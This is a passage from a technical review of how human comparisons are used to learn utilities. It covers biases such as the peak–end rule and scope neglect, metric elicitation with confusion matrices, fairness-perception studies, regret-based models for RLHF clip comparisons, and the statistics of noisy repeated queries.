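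The physicians' answers depended on whether the case concerned one patient or a group. For example, they were more likely to order an inexpensive extra test with a small chance of benefit when the case concerned one patient. Redelmeier and Tversky concluded that physicians gave more weight to personal concerns when they thought about an individual and to general effectiveness when they thought about a group. In another scenario, about a blood condition, students were more likely to recommend a treatment that was risky but better on average when they were deciding for one woman than when they were deciding for many.

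This last result is surprising, because people are usually more willing to accept a favourable gamble if they can play it many times. Wins and losses even out over many plays, and people's choices come closer to maximising the average result. Redelmeier and Tversky themselves found in 1992 that physicians and students were more likely to recommend a risky treatment for a patient with chronic knee pain if they considered repeated treatments. The two findings may differ because good and bad results can even out for one patient who has many treatments, but not for many women who each have one.

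The difference between individuals and groups may not be real, however. DeKay and colleagues (2000) failed to replicate the 1990 results, and other researchers have also found no significant difference, so the evidence is much weaker than for Hsee's result or the peak–end rule. If the effect does exist, the person would be using one set of utilities for an individual, u₁(x, y), and another for each member of a group, u₂(x, y), rather than a shortcut such as an average. A learner that combined order-1 answers with answers about many copies would then be mixing the two sets.

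### The same queries under different shortcuts

Different shortcuts can lead to different wrong answers. The table applies them to two queries of order 10, using the invented utilities. Each entry compares how bad it seems to misread the stop signs and the postboxes, and a person chooses the list with the lower figure. For the peak–end rule, a correct reading counts as 0 and the last image is a postbox. All figures were calculated for this report.

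| What the person compares | Two stop signs against eight postboxes | One stop sign against nine postboxes |
|---|---|---|
| Total of the gaps | 1.8 against 1.6 | 0.9 against 1.8 |
| Gap × number^0.44 | 1.2 against 0.5 (right) | 0.9 against 0.5 (wrong) |
| Average gap of the mistakes | 0.9 against 0.2 (right) | 0.9 against 0.2 (wrong) |
| Peak and end | 0.45 against 0.2 (right) | 0.45 against 0.2 (wrong) |
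| Number of mistakes | 2 against 8 (wrong) | 1 against 9 (right) |

Underweighting numbers, averaging the mistakes and remembering the peak all bias people towards the list that protects the most serious instance, while counting biases them towards the list that protects the most instances. A learner therefore needs to know which shortcut a person uses before it can correct for the bias. A person may also give the right answer to a single query only because their shortcut happens to favour it.

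### When the total is the wrong model

So far, we have counted an answer as wrong if it disagreed with the total. This assumes that the total reflects what people value, and some people may reject that assumption for good reasons.

One reason is fairness. Suppose two decision rules each misdiagnose ten patients with the same illness. The errors of one rule all fall on people from the same town, while those of the other are spread evenly over ten towns. The total utilities are equal, but someone may prefer the second rule because nobody's town bears the whole cost. We could describe this person's judgment as

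total utility − λ × inequality between towns,

where λ is how much total utility they would give up to reduce inequality by one unit. No set of utilities for individual patients would reproduce their choices. Ellis and Freeman provide some evidence that people care about such things, since most of the 102 people in their experiment on dividing money gave two recipients equal amounts in some of the tasks.

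Attitudes to risk can have a similar effect. A fault that makes one car in a thousand miss a stop sign every day may cause as many accidents on average as a fault that rarely occurs but affects every car at once. Someone who fears the second fault more has not made a mistake in adding up the harms. Nor has someone who would accept bad advice on either of two prompts but not on both.

A third possibility is that the value of one thing depends on what else a person is getting. In a telephone survey, Kahneman and Knetsch asked people what they would pay for better rescue equipment. People who valued it by itself offered $123 on average. The figure was $75 for those who first valued disaster preparedness as a whole, which included the equipment, and $14 for those who started with environmental services in general. Carson argues that economic theory predicts such differences. People who have already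 committed money to other public goods have less left to spend, and the other goods may partly meet the same need. Similarly, a second warning about the same danger may be worth less than the first.

Diminishing concern is a problem for a learner only when it changes how a person ranks the lists. If a person minds each additional unit of total harm slightly less than the one before, they still rank the list with less total harm as better, because their concern still rises with the total. The ranking can change only if concern diminishes within a category, for instance if the tenth misread postbox matters less than the first while the first misread stop sign keeps its full weight.

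The answers to the bird survey could likewise reflect either people's values or an error. If people care about the survival of the species, saving 2,000 birds and saving 200,000 may be almost equally unimportant, since even the larger number is only about 2% of the population. If they care about each bird's suffering, the flat payments are an error. A third explanation is that people doubted the larger number could be saved. In another survey on Carson's list, people valued saving all of Kentucky's horse farms less than saving 75% of them, probably because they doubted that anyone could save them all, not because they misjudged the quantity.

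### How to tell a mistake from a value

The clearest evidence of a mistake is a choice that no sensible set of values could justify. Choosing A and D in the 1981 experiment qualifies, because that combination pays $10 less than B and C whether the person wins or loses. Valuing Hsee's larger dinnerware set below the smaller one comes close, since the owner could throw away the broken pieces and still have seven more intact pieces than the smaller set contains. Choosing the longer trial in cold water is less clearly a mistake, because a person might accept a little more pain for a better memory. The peak–end rule would then partly describe what they want.

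When a choice alone doesn't show whether someone made a mistake, changing the presentation can help. A choice that reflects a person's values should stay the same when the same facts are presented differently. Hsee's participants reversed their judgments when they saw both sets, and Rabin and Weizsäcker's laboratory participants stopped choosing the worse combination when they could see what it added up to, so these results suggest mistakes. The physicians' answers are harder to interpret because neither description of the patients is obviously more complete. If a physician gives different answers about one patient and about a hundred, the answers can't both fit additive utilities, but this doesn't show which one the physician should change.

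Researchers can also decide in advance what each outcome is worth, so that people's errors cannot express a concern for fairness. Mezzadri and Woodford did this when they paid people for identifying the sequence with the larger average, and so did Ellis and Freeman in their shopping experiment. But such tasks also remove the moral judgments that a learner is meant to learn, so they can show that people combine numbers badly without showing how people weigh many lives or injuries together.

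A better test for real values is to change only the feature that the supposed value depends on. In the bird survey, one group could read that 200,000 birds are 2% of the population and another that they are 50%. The second group should pay more if people care about the survival of the species, and the same as the first if they ignore quantity altogether.

Asking people to explain themselves is less reliable. Wu's participants often gave reasons for choices they had not made, so a physician who defends answering differently for one patient than for a hundred may be inventing the defence. It would be more informative to show the physician both answers side by side, let them choose which to keep, and give them a new pair of cases a week later. If the difference returns after this chance to remove it, it is more likely to reflect something they value.

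The same approach would work for the road signs. A researcher could ask people to compare one missed stop sign with three, nine and 27 misread postboxes, and separately vary whether the postboxes are all on one street or spread across a city. A person who neglects numbers will give nearly the same answer for three postboxes as for 27, wherever they are. A person who cares about how the errors are spread will respond to both the number and the location, and no sum of utilities for single images can represent their answers.

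## What happens when people compare whole decision rules or long stretches of behaviour?

An ∞-comparison covers more predictions than a person could read, but people can compare two decision rules if someone first counts each rule's mistakes. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method based on this idea, called *metric elicitation*. A person sees how many errors of each kind two classifiers make and picks the better classifier. The learner uses a series of these choices to infer how much each kind of error matters to that person.

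### Comparing classifiers by their errors

The counts come in a *confusion matrix*, a table that compares a classifier's labels with the correct ones. This one covers a road-sign classifier's labels for 100 images.

| | Classifier reads a stop sign | Classifier reads a postbox |
|---|---|---|
| Image shows a stop sign | 47 | 3 |
| Image shows a postbox | 14 | 36 |

With the usual utility gaps of 0.9 and 0.2, this classifier loses 3 × 0.9 + 14 × 0.2 = 5.5 in utility over the 100 images. Someone who compares two such tables is answering a query of order 100 without counting anything, but they still have to decide how many misread postboxes are as bad as one missed stop sign.

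The learner can find that number by varying a threshold. Suppose the classifier estimates the probability p that an image shows a stop sign, and reads it as one if p is at or above the threshold. Reading the image as a postbox loses 0.9 × p on average, and reading it as a stop sign loses 0.2 × (1 − p). Reading it as a stop sign loses less when p is above 0.2/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.18, so that is the best threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the two gaps, so a learner that finds the threshold a person likes best can calculate the ratio from it.

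The next table gives the errors at five thresholds. The counts follow from a simulated example that Hiranandani and colleagues used to test their method, and the losses use the invented gaps (own calculations).

| Threshold | Missed stop signs | Misread postboxes | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 10.0 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 14 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 7 | 7.7 |
| 0.75 | 14 | 3 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 45.0 |

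The learner asks the person to compare neighbouring rows. Someone with these gaps prefers 0.25 to both 0 and 0.5, so their best threshold lies between 0 and 0.5. The learner then tries five thresholds within that range, and each further round halves the range again. The options soon become nearly equal. In the second round, the losses at thresholds 0.125 and 0.25 differ by only about 0.001 before rounding.

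Comptron also ends up with close questions, but it measures every instance separately. Metric elicitation with two labels needs to measure only one ratio, because it gives all errors of the same kind the same weight.

Hiranandani and colleagues assume that people may answer wrongly only when the two classifiers are nearly equal in value. This rules out someone who always picks the classifier that misses fewer stop signs. That person would choose the classifier in the first row of the table over the one in the second, although the first one's loss is almost twice as large.

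### Ten people and a cancer test

The 2019 experiments used simulated answers. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, were the first to try the method on people, as far as they knew. They trained a classifier on a public dataset of 699 breast-tissue samples to predict whether a patient had cancer. Ten subjects then compared versions of the classifier with different thresholds and chose the one they preferred. All ten were aged 25 to 28 and had finished or were studying for a graduate degree. Half had no knowledge of machine learning.

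Each screen showed two confusion matrices side by side, both as flow charts and as bar charts, with counts out of 100 patients. The search stopped once the range of possible thresholds was no wider than 0.05, which takes five rounds. Each round had at most three questions, according to Hiranandani's doctoral thesis, *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (2021), which describes the same study more fully. The subjects then answered fifteen more comparisons without knowing that the search was over. Ali and colleagues used these to check how often the weights they had found predicted the subject's choice.

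The table groups the subjects by result. The weights on healthy patients and cancer patients add up to 1, so a weight of 0.125 on healthy patients makes a missed cancer seven times as bad as a false alarm.

| Weight on healthy patients | False alarms that equal one missed cancer | Subjects | Check answers that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 31 | 2 | 87%, 100% |
| 0.125 | 7 | 3 | 87%, 93%, 93% |
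| 0.141 | 6 | 3 | 87%, 100%, 100% |
| 0.328 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.359 | 1.8 | 1 | 87% |

The weights predicted 136 of the 150 check answers, and nine of the ten subjects had a match rate above 85%. In interviews afterwards, all the subjects said that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse. They agreed that comparing two matrices was easier than naming a number. This supports the claim that people can compare utilities more easily than state them, though the evidence comes from only ten people.

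Even with a tolerance of 0.05, the ratios at the extremes are imprecise. After five rounds, the remaining range of possible weights is about 0.03 wide. For the two subjects at 0.031, the true weight could be from 0.016 to 0.047 even if they made no errors, so one missed cancer could equal from 20 to 63 false alarms. For a subject at 0.141, it could equal only from 5.4 to 7 false alarms (own calculations).

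### How much the check questions show

Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline for judging whether a match rate of 87% was good. Hiranandani's thesis describes how the study generated the check questions, which makes it possible to estimate a rough baseline. The matrices came from a small circle around a classifier that finds half of the cancers and correctly clears half of the healthy patients. Differences between two random points in a circle are equally likely to go in any direction, so in about half of the pairs one classifier should be better on both counts. Anyone who wants fewer errors could choose between those pairs without weighing missed cancers against false alarms.

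A subject who got those pairs right and tossed a coin for the rest would match the elicited weights about 75% of the time, and the lowest match rate in the study, 73%, is no better. Several simple rules would also do well. For the six subjects with weights of 0.125 or 0.141, always choosing the classifier with fewer missed cancers would agree with the elicited weights on about 95% of check questions, or all but one of the fifteen. Even counting all errors equally would agree about 80% of the time (own calculations).

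The high match rates therefore show that most subjects were not answering at random, but they are weak evidence that the search found the right ratio. Someone who thought a missed cancer was three times as bad as a false alarm would answer only about one check question in fifteen differently from someone who thought it was seven times as bad. A better check would use pairs in which one classifier misses fewer cancers and the other raises fewer false alarms, with the numbers chosen so that ratios of three and seven give opposite answers.

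Most subjects said in the interviews that they preferred the classifier with fewer missed cancers. Some also looked at the tradeoff, and one accepted more missed cancers when the alternative was a very large number of false alarms. Someone who always chose fewer missed cancers would finish at a weight of 0.016, the lowest the search can return. Two subjects finished at 0.031, the next value up, and rounding may explain the difference. Because counts were out of 100, some pairs showed the same number of missed cancers and differed only in false alarms, which gives even that person a reason to prefer the higher threshold. The two subjects may really believe that one missed cancer outweighs 31 false alarms, or they may have a habit of looking at a single number.

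Neither account of the study reports repeated questions, so the fourteen mismatches could come from noise, bias or the coarseness of the search. Hiranandani noticed that subjects seemed to take longer when the matrices were close, although the researchers did not record response times. Some subjects also said these pairs were hard. Both observations fit the assumption that errors occur near ties.

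The design also avoids two difficulties of higher-order comparisons. Subjects didn't have to judge 100 patients one by one, and they only had to add up a few counts. This makes the task easier, but only because every missed cancer has the same weight. In reality, one classifier might miss ten early cancers that doctors will catch at the next examination, while another misses eight advanced ones. The first has the worse confusion matrix but may still be the better classifier. At least one subject wanted to know the stage of the cancers, and others asked about the consequences of a wrong prediction.

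No larger replication seems to have appeared. Later papers have extended the method and tested it on simulated answers. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) covers preferences about differences in error rates between groups, which a fixed weight per error cannot express. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) adds factors such as running costs and speed.

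### Ten cases on one screen

In two larger studies, people saw the individual cases instead of the counts. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, asked online workers to compare two algorithms that each made predictions about the same ten people. In one scenario the algorithms predicted whether defendants would commit another crime, and in the other they predicted the risk of skin cancer. The workers saw each person's race, gender and true outcome. Both algorithms made the same number of mistakes, and the workers were asked which one was more discriminatory.

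The researchers wanted to know which mathematical definition of fairness best matched each person's answers. They chose each question based on the earlier answers, so twenty were enough. In their simulations, random questions would have taken at least 600. They predicted that most answers about crime would fit equal rates of false alarms or missed cases across groups, and that most answers about cancer would fit equal accuracy. Instead, the best fit in both scenarios was *demographic parity*, which requires only that an algorithm give each group the same share of positive predictions, whether or not the predictions are right.

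One possible explanation is that people used demographic parity because it was easier to check. They only had to count the positive predictions in each group, while the other definitions also required them to compare each prediction with the truth. Srivastava and colleagues tested this with a version of the experiment that explained the other definitions and calculated the relevant figures. The result was the same, which suggests that the difficulty of the calculation was not the main reason.

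If so, many people judged the ten predictions by a property of the whole set. No sum of utilities for individual cases can represent demographic parity, because whether a positive prediction makes the set fairer depends on the other nine predictions. But the question was about discrimination, not about which algorithm was better overall, so it may have drawn people's attention to group shares.

The second study suggests that the question did matter. Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, showed 837 online workers two models that predicted which of ten job applicants an employer would hire, and asked which was better. Each person made twenty choices. They fitted a Bradley–Terry type response model to each person's answers, with weights on four measures of accuracy and three of fairness. Only one group, of 22 people, clearly prioritised equal shares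 of positive predictions for Black and white applicants. About 89% of participants fell into two groups with no particular preference on any fairness measure.

Those two groups, of 377 and 368 people, appear to want opposite things. One gave a high weight to *specificity*, the share of rejected applicants whom the model predicted would be rejected, and a low weight to *precision*, the share of predicted hires who were hired. The other did the reverse. But both measures fall when a model wrongly predicts a hire, so it is hard to see why so many people would favour one and dislike the other.

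Noise is a simpler explanation. Twenty answers are few for estimating seven overlapping weights, and when two measures move together, random errors can push one weight up and the other down. This would happen in either direction about equally often, producing two groups of similar size with opposite weights. The two groups also differed little in education, income, politics and other attributes. Yokota and Nakao used a different pair of models for every choice, so there are no repeated answers to test this explanation. Also, 94.8% of participants said they had experience developing machine-learning models, a surprisingly high share for online workers, which raises doubts about how carefully some of them answered.

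The study's ten-row queries were also easier than they looked. To avoid overloading people, the researchers let the two models differ on only two applicants and highlighted those rows. If utilities are additive, the other eight rows cancel, so the query has order two. Those eight rows matter only to someone who cares about the balance of the whole set.

### Comparing policies by their results

A researcher can simulate a decision rule and show people the results, instead of counting the rule's errors. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, did this for rules that decide which COVID-19 patients get a critical-care bed. They generated 25 rules that score patients by age and waiting time, and simulated each one with British data from the spring and summer of 2020. For each rule, the 193 participants saw 14 figures: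 the number of life-years saved, the overall chance of survival, and the chances of survival and of getting a bed in each of six age groups.

Participants answered ten comparisons chosen by an algorithm that adapts to earlier answers and ten chosen at random. A program used each set of answers to recommend a rule. The last question asked participants to choose between the two recommendations. Of the 155 people with a preference, 94 chose the rule based on the adaptive questions and 61 chose the rule based on the random ones.

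The result would be unlikely if people had picked between the final two rules at random, but it doesn't show how reliable their answers were. Participants took 6.5 minutes on average for the whole questionnaire, which leaves less than 20 seconds for each comparison of 28 figures, so they probably looked at only a few of the figures. The adaptive procedure may also have recommended more popular rules for reasons unrelated to the individual's answers. Johnston and colleagues could have tested for this by also offering each person the rule recommended to someone else.

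### Comparing clips of behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. When nobody can write down a suitable reward, people can compare two short clips of the program's behaviour, and the program infers the reward from their choices. A clip covers many time steps, each with its own decision, so the comparison resembles a higher-order query. But each decision in a clip affects which situation comes next, whereas Bhatia and colleagues' two lists contain decisions about the same instances.

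*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes the usual response model, which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the summed reward of each clip.

Knox and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), proposed that people judge a clip by how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this shortfall *regret*. When actions have certain results, it is

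regret = V(start) − [reward in the clip + V(end)],

where V is the most reward that the program could still collect from a given situation onwards. Regret here measures the quality of a clip, not the loss from learning the wrong rule.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes until it reaches a door five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the door, and in the other it takes two steps away.

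| Clip | Reward in the clip | Best total from the start | Best total from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the door | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away from the door | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

The summed rewards are equal, so the usual model predicts a 50/50 split. With regret in place of reward, the formula predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98% of the time. The 2023 paper gives a similar example, in which both clips have a reward of −2, and suggests that its readers would probably prefer the one with lower regret.

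Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences in a task where chance plays no part in the results of actions. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), regret described these preferences better than summed reward did, and the reward functions inferred using regret matched people's aims more closely.

When the result of each action is certain, as in this task, regret is equivalent to the change in the total reward one can expect, so the experiment cannot separate the two. They differ when luck is involved. If a robot takes the shortest route and a gust of wind blows it off course, its expected reward falls, but its regret stays at zero because it made the right decision. The experiment doesn't show whether people would judge the robot's behaviour to be worse because of the wind.

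Despite this finding, people's answers can fit an additive model if the learner adds the right quantity, because the regret of a clip is the sum of the regret at each step. If someone consistently prefers one of two clips with equal total reward only because of where the robot is heading, a learner that assumes summed reward would wrongly infer that the rewards differ.

Regret also complicates the evidence on the peak–end rule. A person who cares about regret has good reason to pay attention to the end of a clip, because the robot's last position determines what it can still achieve. A researcher could separate this reason from a bias towards the last moment by using clips that start and end in the same positions and collect the same rewards in a different order. Regret would then be equal, and any preference for the clip with the better ending would suggest the peak–end rule.

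### The length of a clip

A longer clip contains more decisions, but it doesn't always make the better behaviour easier to recognise. That depends largely on whether the difference between the clips is spread over many steps or confined to one. The table applies the square-root and proportional laws from earlier to the robot. In one clip the robot always heads for the door, which is now far enough away that the walk lasts the whole clip. In the middle column, the robot in the other clip walks away from the door at every step. In the last column it does so only once, which loses two points, one for the step away and one for the step back. The figures assume that people judge by regret with Bradley–Terry errors, and that the noise grows with the length of the clip (own calculations).

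| Length of clip and noise law | Right answers if every step differs | Right answers if one step differs |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 88% | 88% |
| 16 steps, square-root law | over 99% | 62% |
| 16 steps, proportional law | 88% | 53% |

If one program is consistently better, longer clips help under the square-root law, but under either law a single mistake becomes hard to notice in a long clip. People may do better than the last column implies, because a robot that turns the wrong way stands out. They may do worse with very short clips than the first row implies, because one step rarely shows a program's goal.

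To choose a clip length, a developer would therefore need to know the error rate and the time per answer at several lengths. If a 16-step clip takes eight times as long to judge as a two-step clip, the learner could get eight short answers in the time it takes to get one long one. Those eight answers may carry more information about individual decisions, even if each is less reliable, but they would not show whether the program recovers from its mistakes.

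### Judging rules and judging cases

People can also state what they want from a decision rule without seeing any of its decisions. If they add up utilities consistently, these stated preferences should lead to the same rule as their judgments of individual cases.

Whitfill and Slocum's small test is one of the few to compare judgements of single responses with judgements of whole models in the same people. The payments people stated for single responses usually agreed with their choice between two models. But the labellers had just seen all three pairs of responses, and three pairs are easy to remember.

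Research on fairness compares the levels less directly. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), 18 people without specialist knowledge chose among fairness measures for an AI system. Nine put a measure of *individual fairness* first, meaning one based on whether similar people get similar decisions. Seven preferred measures that compare subgroups, and there was no consensus on any measure. The ten-case comparisons by Srivastava and colleagues pointed to demographic parity, which compares only groups. The two studies also differ in many other ways, including their participants, scenarios and options, so the level of the question may not explain the different results.

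People also disagree in larger surveys. In *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders*, Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States to choose among four fairness measures in three scenarios. Preferences differed significantly between countries.

Each kind of question leaves something out. People who endorse a rule in general terms may not foresee cases where they would object to it. Judging a single case shows them exactly who is affected, but not how often such cases occur. Counts and simulated results, which fall between the two, show how often something happens but not to whom.

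The road signs would allow a direct test, because all three kinds of question can measure the same ratio. A researcher could ask people how many misread postboxes are as bad as one missed stop sign, then infer the ratio separately from their choices between small sets of images and from their choices between confusion matrices. With additive utilities and the invented gaps, all three answers should be 4.5. Someone who underweights large numbers might state 4.5 but, when comparing matrices, accept 20 misread postboxes to avoid one missed stop sign. Repeating each part a week later would show how much of the difference between the answers is noise.

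## How does random error reach the learned utilities?

Repeating a question shows how noisy a person's answers are, and it can also remove much of the noise. Rob-Comptron, the version of Comptron that Bhatia and colleagues designed for people who sometimes answer wrongly, asks every query J times and acts on the majority answer. The rest of the halving search stays the same. The number of repeats is

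J = 8/(1 − 2η)² × log(nT/δ).

η is the maximum error rate, n is the number of instances in the sample, and T = log₂k − 1 is the number of halving rounds for each instance. δ is the allowed probability of failure, and the logarithm is natural. With probability at least 1 − δ, every majority is right and the estimates are as accurate as Comptron's, within 2/k of the largest gap.

The first factor reflects how many answers are needed to distinguish signal from noise. In J answers, right answers should outnumber wrong ones by J(1 − 2η) on average, but this difference varies randomly by about √J. The average difference has to be several times larger than the random variation, so J has to grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)².

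| Error rate η | 1/(1 − 2η)² |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 30% (Ann) | 6.25 |
| 40% | 25 |
| 49% | 2,500 |

The second factor is needed because one wrong majority can spoil an estimate, and the search relies on n × T of them. Each may therefore fail with a probability of at most δ/(nT). The chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially as J grows, so J needs to grow only logarithmically with nT. At k = 16 and δ = 0.05, going from 100 instances to 10,000 raises J by only about half.

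A learner can't avoid the first factor by asking different questions instead of repeating the same ones. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Shapira and colleagues (2024) study a learner that sees which of two policies an official prefers and how much each policy benefits every person affected. They assume each recorded preference is wrong with a known probability ρ, and the number of comparisons their guarantee requires again grows with 1/(1 − 2ρ)².

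Their learner corrects its score for the noise. Normally it would count 0 when its prediction matches a label and 1 when it doesn't. With ρ = 0.3, it counts −0.75 for a match and 1.75 for a mismatch. A correct prediction matches 70% of the time, so its average score is 0.7 × (−0.75) + 0.3 × 1.75 = 0. A wrong prediction averages 1. Both averages are the same as they would be without noise. But the scores for a match and a mismatch are now 2.5 times as far apart, so averages fluctuate more, and the learner needs about 2.5² = 6.25 times as many comparisons to compensate, which is the figure in the table for Ann.

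### When longer queries are noisier

Bhatia and colleagues keep η fixed as k rises. The evidence on noise suggests this assumption is optimistic, but no experiment has established which noise law holds for higher-order comparisons.

By the final round of the search, the learner has narrowed the gap down to a range 4/k wide. It tests the midpoint, so the true gap is at most 2/k from the value under test. The query contains k/2 copies of the instance, which multiplies this difference by k/2, so the totals on the two sides differ by at most one largest gap, however many images the query shows.

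Suppose the person senses the difference between the totals with a normally distributed error. In units of the largest gap, the error's standard deviation is 0.5√k under the square-root law and 0.25k under the proportional law, so the two laws agree at k = 4. The table gives the factor 1/(1 − 2η)² when the totals differ by the largest gap, which is the easiest case in the last round (own calculations).

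| Order k | Square-root law | Proportional law |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 26 |
| 64 | 26 | 403 |

For large k, the factor grows in proportion to k under the first law and to k² under the second. Halving the measurement error requires doubling the order k, and so about twice as many repeats per query under the first law and four times as many under the second. With a fixed η, the same reduction in error would require only one more round of halving.

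For 100 instances, δ = 0.05 and k = 16, the formula gives a worst-case bound of about 475 repeats per query under the square-root law. The law implies an error rate of 31% here, and at that rate 81 repeats would make each majority reliable enough (own calculation). Early rounds usually need fewer because the totals are further apart. Even at 81 repeats per query, 100 instances with three rounds each would take 24,300 answers, or over 67 hours of work for one person at ten seconds per answer.

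### Spending a fixed number of answers

A learner with a limited budget has to choose between measuring a few instances precisely and many roughly. Suppose it can collect a million answers, the best available rule gets 10% of instances wrong, and the largest gap is 1. The measurement error is then at most 0.1 × 2/k. Take the sampling error as 1/√n, a typical size for an average over n instances. The table uses the formula for J and leaves out the queries needed to find the right decisions and the largest gap (own calculations).

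| Order k | Instances, square-root law | Total error | Instances, proportional law | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5,055 | 0.064 | 5,055 | 0.064 |
| 8 | 1,535 | 0.051 | 876 | 0.059 |
| 16 | 584 | 0.054 | 175 | 0.088 |
| 64 | 105 | 0.101 | 9 | 0.335 |

Order 8 does best under both laws. At order 64 the measurements are very precise, but the budget covers so few instances that the learner can no longer tell which rule is better overall. The best order rises only slowly with the budget. Ignoring logarithms, a thousand times as many answers would raise it about tenfold under the square-root law and less than sixfold under the proportional law.

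These figures depend on Comptron's rule that a higher order must give a finer measurement. A learner could instead use long queries to take coarse measurements. Suppose it only needs to determine which side of a threshold a gap is on, and the gap differs from the threshold by one eighth of the largest gap. Under the square-root law, the factor is 6.8 for a 16-image query and 2.1 for a 64-image query, so the longer query needs about a third as many repeats. But if the longer query takes four times as long to answer, it takes more time overall. Under the proportional law, the factor is 26 for both, so the longer query has no advantage.

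### Near-ties and early mistakes

The calculation for the last round used the easiest case. As the two totals get closer, the error rate approaches one half, so no fixed number of repeats is always enough to settle the answer. This follows from any response model in which the chance of preferring an option changes smoothly with its advantage, including Thurstone's and Bradley–Terry. The two answers are equally likely at a tie and almost equally likely near one, so no upper bound η below one half holds for the error rate on every query.

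Ge and colleagues avoided this problem for utilities that are weighted sums of known features. Their learner also repeats each query, but when the majority is unclear, it treats the options as nearly equal and stops searching in that direction. Let p₀ be the chance of a right answer at the smallest difference the learner needs to detect. If it repeats the query R times, it counts the result as a near-tie when the number of answers for either option is within R(p₀ − ½)/2 of an even split. With p₀ = 0.6 and 1,000 repeats, any number from 450 to 550 is a near-tie. Comptron could use this rule, with the threshold under test as its estimate.

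Treating a near-tie as a tie does little harm because the gap is close to the threshold, and even a wrong answer there does limited harm. The next table shows Comptron at k = 16 when it asks each question once and only the first answer is wrong. The first query compares eight copies of an instance with four copies of the one with the largest gap. The error has a standard deviation of twice the largest gap, as under the square-root law (own calculations).

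| True gap | Totals in the first query | Chance of a wrong answer | Final estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 3.92 against 4 | 48% | 0.625 | 0.135 |
| 0.30 | 2.4 against 4 | 21% | 0.625 | 0.325 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 against 4 | 4% | 0.625 | 0.575 |

In all three cases, the wrong answer moves the search into the range from 0.5 to 1, and later answers can only lower it to the bottom of that range. For the gap of 0.49, the resulting error is barely larger than the 0.125 that Comptron allows anyway. For the gap of 0.05, the learner treats a trivial mistake as a serious one, though this rarely happens.

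These errors partly average out over many instances, since a decision rule depends on the total loss from its mistakes and not on any single gap. Some error remains because a small gap has more room to be overestimated than underestimated, and the reverse is true of a large one, so noise pulls the estimates towards the middle. With single answers in this example, instances with a gap of 0.3 get an average estimate of 0.40, up from 0.375 without noise, and instances with a gap of 1 get 0.92.

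This can change which rule the learner picks. Suppose cluster A has a gap of 1 and holds 20% of the instances, and cluster B has a gap of 0.3 and holds 50%. A rule that gets A wrong loses 0.20, and one that gets B wrong loses 0.15. Without noise, Comptron estimates these losses as 0.20 and 0.19 and picks the better rule. With one noisy answer per query, it estimates them as about 0.18 and 0.20 and picks the worse one (own calculations). More instances would make the wrong choice more certain. The search turns the person's purely random errors into a systematic error in the learned gaps, and the learner has to repeat its queries to shrink that error.

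Better search methods can avoid committing so early. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) studies a row of n biased coins, sorted by their chance of landing heads, and asks how many flips it takes to find where that chance crosses a target, to within ε. A learner measuring a utility gap has the same problem. Each possible number of copies is a coin, and the chance that the person prefers the other list crosses one half at the point of balance. Earlier work had shown that the number of flips must grow as log n/ε². Gretta and Price give a practical algorithm that comes close to the best possible constant. Its extra flips for high confidence are added to those for a long row, whereas Rob-Comptron multiplies the two requirements. That would save a learner many repeats, but the 1/ε² remains, and it corresponds to 1/(1 − 2η)², so near-random answers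 still require many repeats under any search strategy.

### Asking the same person again

The formula for J requires repeated answers to be independent, and people's are unlikely to be. Someone who remembers an earlier answer may give it again. Answers can also change what people prefer. Wu cites choice-blindness research in which switching the faces people had chosen shifted their later choices. A first answer that comes from chance or a slip could similarly influence later ones.

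As with raters who share working conditions, even a weak correlation makes extra answers worth little. If the errors in any two answers to the same query have a correlation of r, then J answers are worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.1, Rob-Comptron's 475 repeats are worth fewer than ten. At an error rate of 31%, the majority would be wrong for roughly one query in ten however often the learner asked (own calculations). For 81 independent answers, the figure is less than one in 6,000.

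A learner can reduce the dependence by spreading the repeats over several days and changing the layout, as the kidney studies did, but this doesn't remove bias.

### Flipped labels and reward models

Developers of language models usually collect one label per pair instead of repeating a comparison hundreds of times. They then fit a reward model to all the labels, so errors on similar pairs can offset each other.

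Under Bradley–Terry, we can calculate how random flips change the score differences such a model learns. If people would choose a response with probability p and a share ρ of the labels is flipped at random, the recorded share is ρ + (1 − 2ρ)p. Take one pair whose scores differ by 3 and another whose scores differ by 1, so that people choose the better response 95% and 73% of the time. With 20% flips, the recorded shares are 77% and 64%, and the model infers differences of about 1.2 and 0.6 (own calculations). It still ranks the responses in both pairs correctly, but the first difference is now only about twice as large as the second instead of three times, which matters if a learner has to decide which mistakes to accept.

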